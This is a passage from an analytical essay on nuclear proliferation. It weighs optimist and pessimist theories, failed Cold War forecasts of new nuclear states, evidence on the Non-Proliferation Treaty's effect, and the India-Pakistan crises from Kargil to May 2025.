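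Pessimists can be vague about how a vulnerable arsenal or an accident would lead to war. A badly hidden arsenal invites attack only if the enemy wants a war and knows how badly hidden it is. A bomb that falls off an aircraft may kill people nearby, but nobody is likely to mistake it for an attack outside a crisis, though somebody might during one. The greatest danger may therefore come from leaders who start crises, perhaps because the bomb has made them bolder, and less from careless armies.

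Waltz's account also has a problem here. He borrows from the American strategist Thomas Schelling the idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which an attacker holds back because events might get out of hand. But the threat deters only if events really might get out of hand. Two governments can each rationally accept a small risk of nuclear war in the hope that the other will back down first, and this can eventually lead to nuclear war even if neither army makes a mistake. In Sokolski's book, Kroenig and Rebecca Davis Gibbons describe how seven of today's nuclear-armed states might come to use the weapons first.

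Knopf thinks the debate has become too much of a contest between theories. Waltz's theory could predict correctly in nearly every case and still be a bad guide to policy if the exception were a nuclear war. Knopf also argues that nuclear weapons both stabilise and destabilise, so a government has to weigh these effects against each other, along with the economic, environmental and political drawbacks of an arsenal.

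Suppose a bomb would eliminate a country's 2 per cent yearly chance of an invasion that would kill 100,000 people, but would bring a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a nuclear disaster that would kill a million. On average it would prevent 2,000 deaths a year and cause 1,000, so the country would be better off with it. If the chance of invasion were only 0.5 per cent, the bomb would prevent 500 deaths a year and cause 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how Waltz could be right about a few threatened states while Sagan is right about most others.

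Arms Control Wonk's *Proliferation Optimism vs. Pessimism, Revisited* concludes that the pessimists have not won the debate, since there has been no rush of new nuclear states, but that nothing has proved the optimists right either.

### Good for the owner, good for the region

*The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, a reply to Mearsheimer in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, separates two claims that his argument combines: that Ukrainian nuclear weapons would make the region more peaceful, and that they would make Ukraine safer. Either could be true without the other. Mearsheimer believed both because he expected Poland and Germany to feel safer beside a nuclear-armed Ukraine than beside a Russia that had reconquered it. An Iranian bomb could easily make Iran safer without making its region more peaceful, or the reverse.

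If Waltz is right, limits on proliferation mainly serve the states that already have the bomb, which keep more freedom to threaten everyone else. His argument implies that if two rivals fear each other's armies, a treaty that keeps both from getting nuclear weapons leaves them worse off than if both had armed. Harvey Sapolsky, an American scholar writing in Sokolski's book, says that the NPT surely brought important benefits to the Soviet Union and China, because West Germany, Japan and most of the other likely nuclear states would have aimed their weapons at those two countries.

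If Sagan is right, the first country at risk is the new nuclear state itself. Its enemies may attack while it is still building the arsenal, and an accident would most likely happen on its own soil. Its neighbours are next, because they are the most likely targets and would have to deal with fallout and refugees. Limits on proliferation would then protect even governments that resent them. Sagan's theory also gives a reason to distrust a government's judgement that it needs the bomb, because the generals who recommend it may gain money and prestige from a weapon that puts the rest of the country at risk.

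Even if Waltz's argument is correct, it covers only states that seriously fear invasion. He wrote in 1981 that more than forty countries could make nuclear weapons, though far fewer had done so, and that many countries felt fairly secure with their neighbours.

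## Whether many more states would have gone nuclear without limits

The value of limits on proliferation depends on why most of the countries that could have built the bomb did not. Almost everyone gained a lot if the NPT and the pressure around it stopped many of those countries, but if most of their governments never wanted the bomb, the limits prevented little and everyone gained less.

### Forecasts from 1957 to 1975

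In May 1957 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. That month a CIA draft estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* (1957), stated that France could produce a first weapon with its own resources by 1958, Sweden by 1961, and Canada within a year of deciding to. The analysts thought France and Sweden would go ahead unless something deterred them, and that West Germany was "almost certain" to follow France. The final estimate, in June, listed up to ten countries with the potential to build the bomb and gave Japan an even chance of doing so, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). The June estimate also described it as nearly certain that more countries would have nuclear weapons within ten years.

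American analysts wrote a longer estimate in July 1958 and another in September 1960, seven months after France's first test. According to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a history of these forecasts, the analysts estimated in 1960 that West Germany could have a bomb in 6 to 8 years, Sweden in 7 to 8, and a joint European effort in 3 to 6. They thought China might test one between 1962 and 1964. They considered a Swedish or West German programme unlikely unless circumstances changed.

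That year the National Planning Association, a private American research group, ranked countries by their industry and technology. It concluded that 12 could each make two to four plutonium bombs within five years: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, East Germany, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. Another 14 lacked either the technicians or the money. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which all built the bomb later, were not among the 26.

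In February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, sent President Kennedy a secret memo naming eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) describes the memo and reproduces its main table. McNamara thought many more countries might follow, because the cost of a bomb could fall to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time.

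Kennedy made the most famous forecast a month later, and people often misquote it. Yusuf, for example, has him predicting 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states. The transcript, Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, shows that he was including the four existing nuclear states. He feared "10 nuclear powers instead of 4" by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and he thought it possible that a president in the 1970s would face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons. Even his highest figure therefore meant 21 new nuclear states. His forecast applied "unless we are successful", which referred to the talks on banning nuclear tests. He had been gloomier as a candidate. In a 1960 debate, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003), he said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of the next presidential term,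 in 1964, when the actual number was five.

The British writer Leonard Beaton went further in a 1966 book. Yusuf reports that Beaton expected eight countries to acquire nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985, and 32 potential nuclear states by 1995. In 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test, he and John Maddox had published a fairly optimistic book, which pointed out that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada could all build the bomb and had not chosen to.

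India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in December 1975 a CIA study listed ten more countries with both the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. The study said there was "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation" and suggested trying to delay and space out the arrival of new nuclear states.

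| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US estimate, 1957 | More nuclear states by 1967; Canada, France and Sweden able to build the bomb; an even chance for Japan | France, China and Israel armed by 1967; Canada, Sweden and Japan never did |
| US estimate, 1960 | China able to test by 1962–64; West Germany and Sweden able to build a bomb in 6 to 8 years | China tested in 1964; the other two never built one |
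| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 countries able to make a few bombs within five years | France and China did so by 1965, India later, the other nine never |
| McNamara, February 1963 | Eight possible new nuclear states within ten years | China and Israel in that time; India and South Africa later; the other four never |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 10 nuclear states in all by 1970, 15 or 20 by 1975 | Six in 1970; seven in 1975, counting India |
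| Beaton, 1966 | 32 potential nuclear states by 1995 | Eight armed in 1995 |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries with the potential and incentives | Pakistan and South Africa armed; the other eight never did |

(The figure for 1995 includes Pakistan, which had not yet tested, but not the Soviet warheads that Ukraine and Belarus were still returning to Russia.)

The 1957 analysts correctly predicted that the number of nuclear states would grow, and it doubled from three to six in ten years. They were much less successful at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, and none of these lists includes North Korea.

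### Capability and intent

Most forecasters were much better at judging whether countries could build nuclear weapons than whether they would. Yusuf argues that the most pessimistic forecasters seldom distinguished between the two. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to. If Beaton and Maddox were right that Canada could have built a bomb from 1957, it had already resisted.

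McNamara's memo contained the material for a better forecast. His table rated 19 countries by how soon they could test a bomb and by how much they wanted one. Apart from France, which had already tested, the quickest were China, then Canada, then Israel and Sweden. But only four of the 19 had a motivation of "high" or "moderate to high": France, China, Israel and Egypt. Three of those four have nuclear weapons today. Of the other 15, only India does. (South Africa, although one of the eight candidates, is missing from the table.)

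The intelligence agencies also drew the distinction. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), completed in June, three months after Kennedy's press conference, listed eight countries that could afford nuclear weapons and a means of delivering them within ten years. Lavoy, working from a censored copy, presumed that they were McNamara's eight, but a fuller version released in 2026 has Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa. The analysts believed that only China had started a weapons programme, and that Israel would probably try to build a bomb unless outsiders deterred it. They did not expect widespread proliferation in the next decade, which was a good forecast, but it was secret, while Kennedy had made his on television.

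Some of the failed forecasts were really estimates of what countries could do. The National Planning Association said that Belgium could make a bomb by 1965, which may well have been true. People later misread such lists as predictions that every country on them would make one.

The analysts also made mistakes in the other direction. In December 1964 the CIA thought Israel had probably decided not to build nuclear weapons, but according to the historian Avner Cohen, it had a usable one by May 1967. In October 1964, days after China's test, analysts put the chance that India would decide to develop the bomb within a few years at better than even, but India took almost ten years to test a device. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* notes that the same estimate was right about West Germany and Japan. The analysts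 cited domestic opposition in Japan, and public opinion and agreements with allies in West Germany.

Forecasts of this kind can also fail because governments act on them. Kennedy described his numbers as what might happen if diplomacy failed, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban that August. After China's test, Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, urged the American government to study the considerations that mattered in each capital and "operate directly upon them". President Johnson appointed the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, and it concluded that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread. Both the effort and a slower spread followed, but the order of events does not show that the effort slowed the spread.

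### What held them back

Nine of the National Planning Association's 12 leading candidates never acquired nuclear weapons. Five of them (Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany) had American protection. Two more, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, were Soviet allies, and McNamara's table lists "USSR prohibits" in place of the time they would need to build a bomb. The other two, Sweden and Switzerland, were neutral. A superpower's protection or control, already in place before the NPT, could therefore explain the restraint in seven of the nine cases.

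Security guarantees can't be the whole explanation, though. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, points out that Britain and France built the bomb despite having an American guarantee, and that many states without a guarantee never built one. A guarantee might still make a state less likely to arm. A 2014 statistical study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states with guarantees were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

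Cost only partly explains why more states did not build nuclear weapons. The CIA estimated in 1963 that a minimal programme, producing one or two small bombs a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first test and $20–30 million a year after that. West Germany could have afforded this, having spent about $385 million on civilian nuclear work since 1956. Building enough capacity for a useful arsenal, at 15 to 30 bombs a year, would cost $600–700 million before the first test. France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two thirds of it for military purposes. The analysts thought such sums would deter most European governments, which would see little point in a token force.

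Cost was a bigger obstacle for poorer countries, and limits on proliferation may have raised that cost. McNamara expected bombs to get cheaper, but Pelopidas notes that weapons programmes have failed more often as nuclear technology has spread, and that the recent successes took longer than earlier ones. Possible reasons are export controls and the fact that many of the later programmes were in badly run states.

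In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), the political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders' nuclear choices depend on how they stay in power. Leaders who depend on trade, foreign investment and economic growth, as in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, have reason to avoid the bomb because it would frighten investors and provoke sanctions. Leaders who rely on nationalism and a closed economy, as in North Korea, Iraq and Libya, have less to lose. The theory can explain why some states held back despite serious threats, which is hard to explain by threats alone. It fits India less well, because India openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998, seven years after it began to open its economy.

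Solingen's explanation also overlaps with the one that credits the NPT. A government that wants foreign investment has more to lose from a bomb programme if other countries would respond with sanctions or export controls. Domestic politics may therefore determine which states respond to limits, rather than explain restraint on its own.

Other scholars think that few states wanted the bomb. John Mueller, an American political scientist, argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that nuclear weapons are of so little use that most governments see them as a waste of money and effort. He also argues that the campaign to stop them spreading has done great harm, above all in Iraq. Pelopidas blames the word "proliferation", which biologists use for cells that multiply by themselves. He thinks it led experts to expect that nuclear weapons would do the same, and to remember the states that armed and forget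 those that gave up. The most pessimistic count he found listed 39 states that had engaged in activities that could lead to a bomb. Of these, 28 had given up and ten, including South Africa, had succeeded.

Those figures only partly support the idea that demand for nuclear weapons was low. They suggest that about 150 states never took a first step toward them, and the limits had little to do with most of those cases. But 28 states did take one, and low initial demand does not explain why they stopped.

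The earlier and later forecasts were wrong for different reasons. Canada, Italy and Belgium, which often appear on the early lists, had little interest in a national bomb. But most of the ten countries on the CIA's 1975 list had at least explored the option. The United States forced Taiwan and South Korea to end their weapons programmes, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after negotiating with the United States and Britain.

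Lavoy quotes American intelligence officials who concluded in 1985 that the incentives to build the bomb "have not been as strong as once thought", which supports Mueller. They also found that over the previous ten years the drawbacks of a weapon had grown and the expected gains had shrunk. But they gave the nonproliferation regime some of the credit, especially because the superpowers and other suppliers had joined in running it.

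### How much difference the treaty made

States that join the NPT seek nuclear weapons much less often than states that do not. By itself, this is weak evidence that the treaty restrains its members, because a government that has never wanted the bomb gives up nothing it wants by joining. Suppose that 150 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 30 are tempted, and that all of the first group and half of the second join. If the treaty has no effect, and a third of the tempted states try to build a bomb whether or not they have joined, then 5 of the 165 members (3%) will try, compared with 5 of the 15 non-members (33%).

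| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 150 | 0 |
| Tempted | 15 | 15 |
| Try to build a bomb | 5 | 5 |
| Share that try | 3% | 33% |

In this invented example, members are 11 times less likely to try to get nuclear weapons, even though the treaty has no effect. A fair test would compare the 15 tempted members with the 15 tempted non-members and show no difference, but researchers cannot directly observe which governments are tempted.

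Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's attitude to such commitments from the other treaties it had joined, much as political scientists estimate legislators' positions from their votes. They then compared states with similar estimated preferences, some of which had ratified the NPT and some of which had not. The states that had ratified were still significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

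This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, and it counts against the view that the treaty merely recorded decisions states had already made. Coe and Vaynman, who treat the NPT as collusion between the superpowers, also conclude that it reduced proliferation. But a government's record on other treaties is an imperfect guide to its secret interest in a bomb. Only a couple of dozen states have seriously tried to build one, so a few cases can strongly affect the result. Since nearly every state has now joined the treaty, the comparison relies mostly on the decades when more states were outside it.

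The comparison could also understate the treaty's effect. If Argentina's membership reassures a neighbour that has not joined, the neighbour may hold back as well, which narrows the gap between members and non-members. Sweden is a possible example. In 1963 the CIA thought that whether Sweden built the bomb would depend largely on how far nuclear weapons spread to other countries. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, but an agreement that persuaded it that the spread would stop could have affected its decision before it signed.

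### Do nuclear dominoes fall?

Many forecasts assumed that one country's bomb would lead to another's. In 1977 two American analysts, Lewis Dunn and William Overholt, mapped possible chains. One ran from India through Pakistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia to Iraq, Egypt and several others. Another linked Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and a third went from Argentina and Brazil to Chile and then Venezuela. Of the links they drew, only the one from India to Pakistan clearly occurred.

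Bleek concluded in his doctoral thesis, *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation? Why Nuclear Dominoes Rarely Fall* (2010), that states rarely build the bomb in response to another state getting it. West Germany did not follow France, and Japan did not follow China, although McNamara had noted that Japan's motivation to build a bomb, otherwise very low, depended on China. North Korea has now had the bomb for twenty years, and neither South Korea nor Japan has built one, though South Koreans are debating whether to.

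Egypt is an especially useful case because it had no firm guarantee from a superpower. The CIA expected in 1963 that once Israel had the bomb, Egypt would make "a major effort to duplicate the Israeli achievement". Instead, Egypt abandoned its nuclear ambitions around the start of the 1970s, after losing a war to Israel and as Israel's programme was becoming better known. Pelopidas thinks Egypt had the means to continue, since its resources in the 1960s matched or exceeded those of Israel or Pakistan when they began. The CIA thought Egypt lacked most of what it needed and could not build a bomb alone for at least ten years. If the CIA was right, Egypt's restraint is weaker evidence against the domino theory, because Egypt may have been unable to follow Israel.

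The chain-reaction theory looks much stronger if one considers only the states that armed. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb, China to American threats, India partly to China, and Pakistan to India. Most nuclear-armed states had a nuclear-armed enemy before they built a bomb, but most states with such an enemy never built one. People who study only the countries that armed will therefore easily overestimate the danger of a chain reaction.

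The value of preventing one new arsenal depends on how many others it would lead to. If each new nuclear state leads, on average, to *r* others, stopping one prevents 1 + *r* + *r*² + … arsenals, which adds up to 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1. That is two arsenals if *r* is one half and about 1.1 if *r* is one tenth. Bleek's finding suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth, at least while limits are in force. Without limits, *r* might be higher, since Japan could rely on American protection after China's test instead of responding alone.

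### What the forecasts can and cannot prove

The failed forecasts show that states able to build a bomb do not necessarily build one. Removing the NPT alone is unlikely to have produced Beaton's 32 nuclear states, because many of the countries he named had American protection or little interest in the bomb. The treaty cannot account for the whole difference between 32 and nine, because that difference includes Canada, which was already refraining from building a bomb before the treaty existed.

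We would expect to see about as many nuclear states as there are if few governments had wanted the bomb, or if many had wanted it and the limits had worked. So the fact that forecasts were too high does not prove that limits achieved little. The forecasts also mostly assumed that no one would act to prevent proliferation, and several governments did a great deal to prevent it.

Pelopidas's count of 28 states that gave up allows a rough estimate of the range. If limits of all kinds, including guarantees and threats, stopped a quarter of them, there would be about 16 nuclear-armed states without those limits. If they stopped more than half, there would be about 25, which was Kennedy's highest figure. Both figures are only educated guesses, but 16 seems more plausible if only the treaty and the rules around it had been missing, while 25 might be possible if American protection had disappeared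 too.

Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and 25 would form 300, about eight times as many, because *n* states form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Most of these pairs, such as Britain and Pakistan or France and Israel, would never come near a war. Perhaps seven of today's 36 are serious rivals: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with Pakistan and China. Even so, a world with 25 nuclear-armed states would be much more dangerous. If each of the 16 new ones had one or two nuclear-armed rivals, the number of dangerous pairs would rise from seven to between 23 and 39, three to six times as many as now.

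It also matters a great deal which 16 states they were. A Canadian or Swiss bomb would have threatened hardly anyone nearby, so preventing one would have brought the neighbours little benefit. The programmes that outside pressure most clearly stopped were in more dangerous places, but the countries that gained were not always non-nuclear. Taiwan's bomb would have been aimed at China, which already had nuclear weapons, though South Korea's would have been aimed mainly at North Korea, which had none at the time. If limits also stopped West Germany, the Soviet Union probably benefited most. Libya's neighbours, such as Egypt and Tunisia, fit the argument for the treaty much better, since they had no bomb of their own to deter a Libyan one.

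## Whether new nuclear arsenals endanger neighbours most

Preventing a Libyan bomb helped Egypt and Tunisia only if new nuclear arsenals endanger the countries around them. Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty assume they do, while proliferation optimists expect new arsenals to make war less likely. The fullest evidence comes from India and Pakistan, which have had six military crises since both openly tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

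### Six crises in South Asia

India and Pakistan had already fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971. Both claim Kashmir, and a military boundary called the Line of Control divides it between them. Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, traces the later crises in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*. In February 1999, nine months after both countries' nuclear tests, the two prime ministers met in Lahore, and peace seemed possible. But Pakistan's army was already preparing to send soldiers across the Line of Control near Kargil, onto peaks overlooking the road that supplies Indian troops in the far north.

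Pakistan said that the intruders were Kashmiri militants. India attacked uphill and used its air force, but ordered its pilots not to cross the Line of Control. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people. It ended in July 1999, after Pakistan had begun to lose ground and President Clinton had told its prime minister to withdraw.

Optimists stress that the Kargil war between India and Pakistan stayed small. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the most compelling explanation. Pessimists reply that the two countries fought only a year after their nuclear tests, and that Pakistan may have started the war because it expected its bomb to protect it. It is also unclear whether the bomb restrained India. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, compare two scholars' explanations of India's restraint. Ganguly attributes it to Pakistan's arsenal, while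 Kapur, citing the Indian army chief of the time, attributes it mainly to concern for world opinion. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the matter.

In December 2001 members of Pakistan-based militant groups attacked India's parliament. India massed troops on the border, Pakistan did the same, and nearly a million soldiers faced each other. The two armies exchanged artillery fire for months, but neither invaded. India's reserves had taken more than a month to arrive, by which time Pakistan was ready. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser, later said that his government had been fairly certain Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed. Tension eased in June 2002, when an American envoy got Pakistan's president to promise to stop militants from entering Indian Kashmir.

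Khalid Kidwai, the general who oversaw Pakistan's arsenal, credited "Pakistan's nuclear equaliser", much as Waltz would have predicted. Pessimists can point out that Indian strategists then discussed quick, shallow attacks that might not provoke a nuclear response, and that Pakistan built a nuclear missile with a range of only 70 kilometres to deter such attacks. The missile is useful only close to the fighting, so commanders might want to use it early.

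India did not retaliate with force in 2008, after gunmen from Pakistan killed 174 people in Mumbai. In 2016, after an attack on an army camp, it sent raiding parties across the Line of Control. Pakistan denied that the raids had happened, so it did not have to respond.

India went further in February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed at least 40 of its paramilitary troops in Kashmir. Its aircraft bombed what it called a militant training camp at Balakot, in Pakistan proper. Narang and Sagan (2022) note in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* that no nuclear power had ever bombed another's undisputed territory. Pakistani aircraft struck back the next day, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot. Officials on each side told the Americans that the other was preparing nuclear weapons. American diplomacy and the pilot's release ended the crisis within days. Kidwai said Pakistan's response had restored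 stability, while Indian politicians said they had called its nuclear bluff.

The most recent crisis began in April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist spot in Indian Kashmir. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft. The political scientist Christopher Clary, in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), found evidence for up to four. According to Clary, this was also the first time India had fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan had fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India, or the two had attacked each other with drones. On the last night India hit air bases across Pakistan. American officials carried messages between the two governments, whose military commanders agreed on a ceasefire on 10 May. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died, perhaps most of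 them in shelling along the Line of Control.

*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, by the British think tank BASIC, calls the crisis the most severe confrontation between the two countries since 1971, although the 1999 Kargil war killed many more people. The 2025 crisis was severe mainly in its geographic reach, but no piloted aircraft seems to have crossed the border, and the two governments made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. BASIC argues that a shared fear of nuclear war has helped to end such crises because it gives each side some confidence that the other will hold back.

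The pessimists cite an Indian strike on the Nur Khan air base, just over a mile from the organisation that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Clary warned, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that Pakistan may have perceived the strike as more dangerous than India intended. A few hours after the strike, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but within about three hours the defence minister denied that any meeting was scheduled.

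Sood thinks leaders on both sides have managed escalation rather adeptly, while Narang and Sagan think they have mostly been lucky. Six crises are too few to tell who is right. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 53 per cent chance that all six ended without it. If each had carried a 1 per cent chance, the figure would be 94 per cent. The safe record is less than twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. India's responses have also become more forceful since 2008, so the next crisis may be riskier than the last six.

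The death toll is similarly hard to interpret. The wars of 1965 and 1971 each killed thousands of soldiers, and the two countries have fought no war on that scale since 1998. But an insurgency in Kashmir, which Pakistan has supported, began in the late 1980s as Pakistan was acquiring a usable bomb, and it has killed tens of thousands. If the bomb made Pakistan bolder in supporting the insurgents, it may have caused more deaths than it prevented.

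### The stability–instability paradox

Scholars call this possibility the stability–instability paradox, which the American strategist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. When neither side expects a nuclear war, because it would destroy both, each may feel safer starting a smaller fight.

Suppose that an attacker would gain 10 points from seizing some mountain peaks and lose 40 in a full-scale conventional war. Without nuclear weapons, the victim would respond with full-scale war half the time. The attacker would expect to lose 20 points to gain 10, so it would not attack. If both sides have nuclear weapons, the victim fears that a full-scale war would turn nuclear and starts one only a tenth of the time. Even if the attacker would now lose 60 points in such a war, its expected loss is only 6, so the attack is worthwhile.

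In this invented example, the bomb makes any one attack less likely to grow into a major war. But there were no attacks before the bomb, so the total risk of a major war has gone up. Optimists who count only how often attacks escalate could miss this increase.

The paradox is puzzling because, if both governments were certain that a war would never turn nuclear, India could use its larger army freely and Pakistan would have no protection. Bailo and Goldsmith explain how the political scientist Robert Powell dealt with this in a 2015 model. In his account, the danger of nuclear escalation stops India from using its full strength, which lets Pakistan get away with smaller attacks. A weaker state that cares more about the dispute can then make the outcome depend on which side will accept more risk, rather than on which is stronger. Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024)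 also starts from the danger of escalation but emphasises how it discourages conventional war, which becomes much less likely in his model when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons.

These versions have different implications for a threatened neighbour. If safety from nuclear war encourages small attacks, making both arsenals more secure could expose the neighbour to more such attacks. If the danger of nuclear war protects the attacker, the neighbour needs ways to respond that seem unlikely to start one. India has been looking for such responses since 2002. Pakistanis often see this search as the real threat. In Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026), the former Pakistani diplomat Munir Akram writes that India has sought the military means to "crush or coerce Pakistan".

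### What the statistics show

A single rivalry, especially this one, cannot show what new arsenals do in general. Knopf notes that pessimists had long expected deterrence to be harder in South Asia and the Middle East than in the Cold War because of shared borders, religious differences and recent wars. To widen the evidence, researchers use statistical studies of every pair of states in every year.

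Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. War was much less likely when both had them, but smaller disputes were not, which he took as support for the stability-instability paradox. When only one state had them, both disputes and war were more likely. This fits the defenders' premise quite well, since the non-nuclear neighbour would face the extra danger.

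Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, dispute most of this. They point out that the earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Standard statistical models tend to produce such extreme estimates when one group has almost no wars. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war, and were neither more nor less prone to small conflicts. Pairs with one nuclear state had more small conflicts, but not more wars. This seems to be because states expand their interests once they have the bomb, not because weak states use it as a shield against stronger ones.

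Bailo and Goldsmith's data show how thin the evidence is. They cover 167 countries from 1954 to 2010 and score each pair of states from 0 to about 7 for the severity of its conflict each year.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Years of data, all pairs together | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One has them | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
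| Both have them | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Most pairs of states without nuclear weapons are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about, so it is misleading to compare them directly with nuclear pairs, which look 25 times as violent. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict at all, and the five most violent account for more than four fifths of the group's total score. India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter of it, with under 2 per cent of the years.

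The data also cover too few years to measure the risk of war. If each nuclear pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of war every year, there would still be about a one in three chance of finding no wars in 1,115 pair-years of data. The result can therefore depend on whether a researcher counts Kargil as a war.

The other main problem is that states do not get nuclear weapons at random, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. Suppose that 20 states are in dangerous regions, where the yearly chance of a conflict is 20 per cent, and 170 are in safe ones, where it is 1 per cent. Ten of the endangered states build the bomb, which cuts their risk to 15 per cent. The average for all unarmed states is then about 2 per cent, so the nuclear states look about seven times as prone to conflict, even though the bomb reduced their risk.

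Bailo and Goldsmith tried to address this by building an artificial comparison for each rivalry. For India and Pakistan, they took other pairs of states with a similar history of conflict, in which at most one state had nuclear weapons, and weighted them so that together they matched the rivalry's pattern before 1990, when Pakistan is thought to have become a nuclear power. After that date, India and Pakistan had more conflict than the comparison, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, although the data on North Korea cover only a few years. The paradox therefore held in one of the three rivalries, the one scholars already used as their main example.

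In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to use violence, but having the bomb made little difference to how often a state got into a crisis. States with a weapons *programme* had more crises. The years before a state gets the bomb may therefore be at least as dangerous for its neighbours as the years after.

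### What new owners do with the bomb

In a 2009 article, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz found that new nuclear states were more prone to conflict than experienced ones, and that the effect faded as they and their opponents learned what the weapons could do. Waltz had expected such learning, but the early years are still more dangerous for neighbours. However, only ten states have ever built the bomb, so the finding depends on ten cases, several of which date from the tensest years of the Cold War.

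Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo tried to separate the effect of having nuclear weapons from the effect of being in a dangerous region. They used a statistical method that relies on factors that lead states to acquire nuclear weapons but do not otherwise affect conflict. They found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing without much affecting whether it fought. It is hard to be sure that the factors meet this condition, because industry, wealth and rivalry are so closely connected, and the method works only if they do.

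A new nuclear state might not need to fight if it could frighten its neighbours into giving way. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons make such threats more effective, using more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change course. Threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by others. Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear weapons help states deter attacks but not extract concessions, partly because threats to use them over minor demands are not credible.

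Their data would miss a neighbour that gave way before anyone threatened it, which is how intimidation might work best. More worryingly, Beardsley and Asal found in another 2009 article, *Winning with the Bomb*, that a nuclear state in a crisis with a non-nuclear one tended to get its way, and sooner. The two findings are compatible if the bomb helps a state keep what it already holds in a crisis but does not help it when it demands something new.

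Averages may also hide differences between states. Bell (2021), in *Nuclear Reactions*, argues from individual cases that states use the bomb to pursue what their situation already gave them reason to want. Pakistan used it as a shield for small attacks on India. Britain, which was in decline, used it to reassure allies who doubted its strength and to depend less on the United States. The United States took on alliances around the world while sending most of its soldiers home. South Africa, which was fighting in Angola when it acquired the bomb, became more aggressive there.

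If Bell is right, neighbours should worry less about the bomb itself than about what its owner wanted before getting it. Britain's bomb was no danger to Ireland, whereas Angola, which neither had nor wanted a bomb, had good reason to fear South Africa. North Korea is a harder case, because South Korea holds it responsible for sinking a warship in 2010, four years after its first nuclear test, killing 46 sailors. Later that year it shelled a South Korean island. But North Korean agents had blown up a South Korean airliner with 115 people on board in the 1980s, long before the country had a bomb. The bomb therefore did not create North Korea's aggression, although it may have made retaliation riskier.

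### Famine far from the war

So far, new nuclear arsenals have endangered states that have a dispute with the new owner. Most non-nuclear states have no such dispute, but a nuclear war between two other countries could still affect their food supply.

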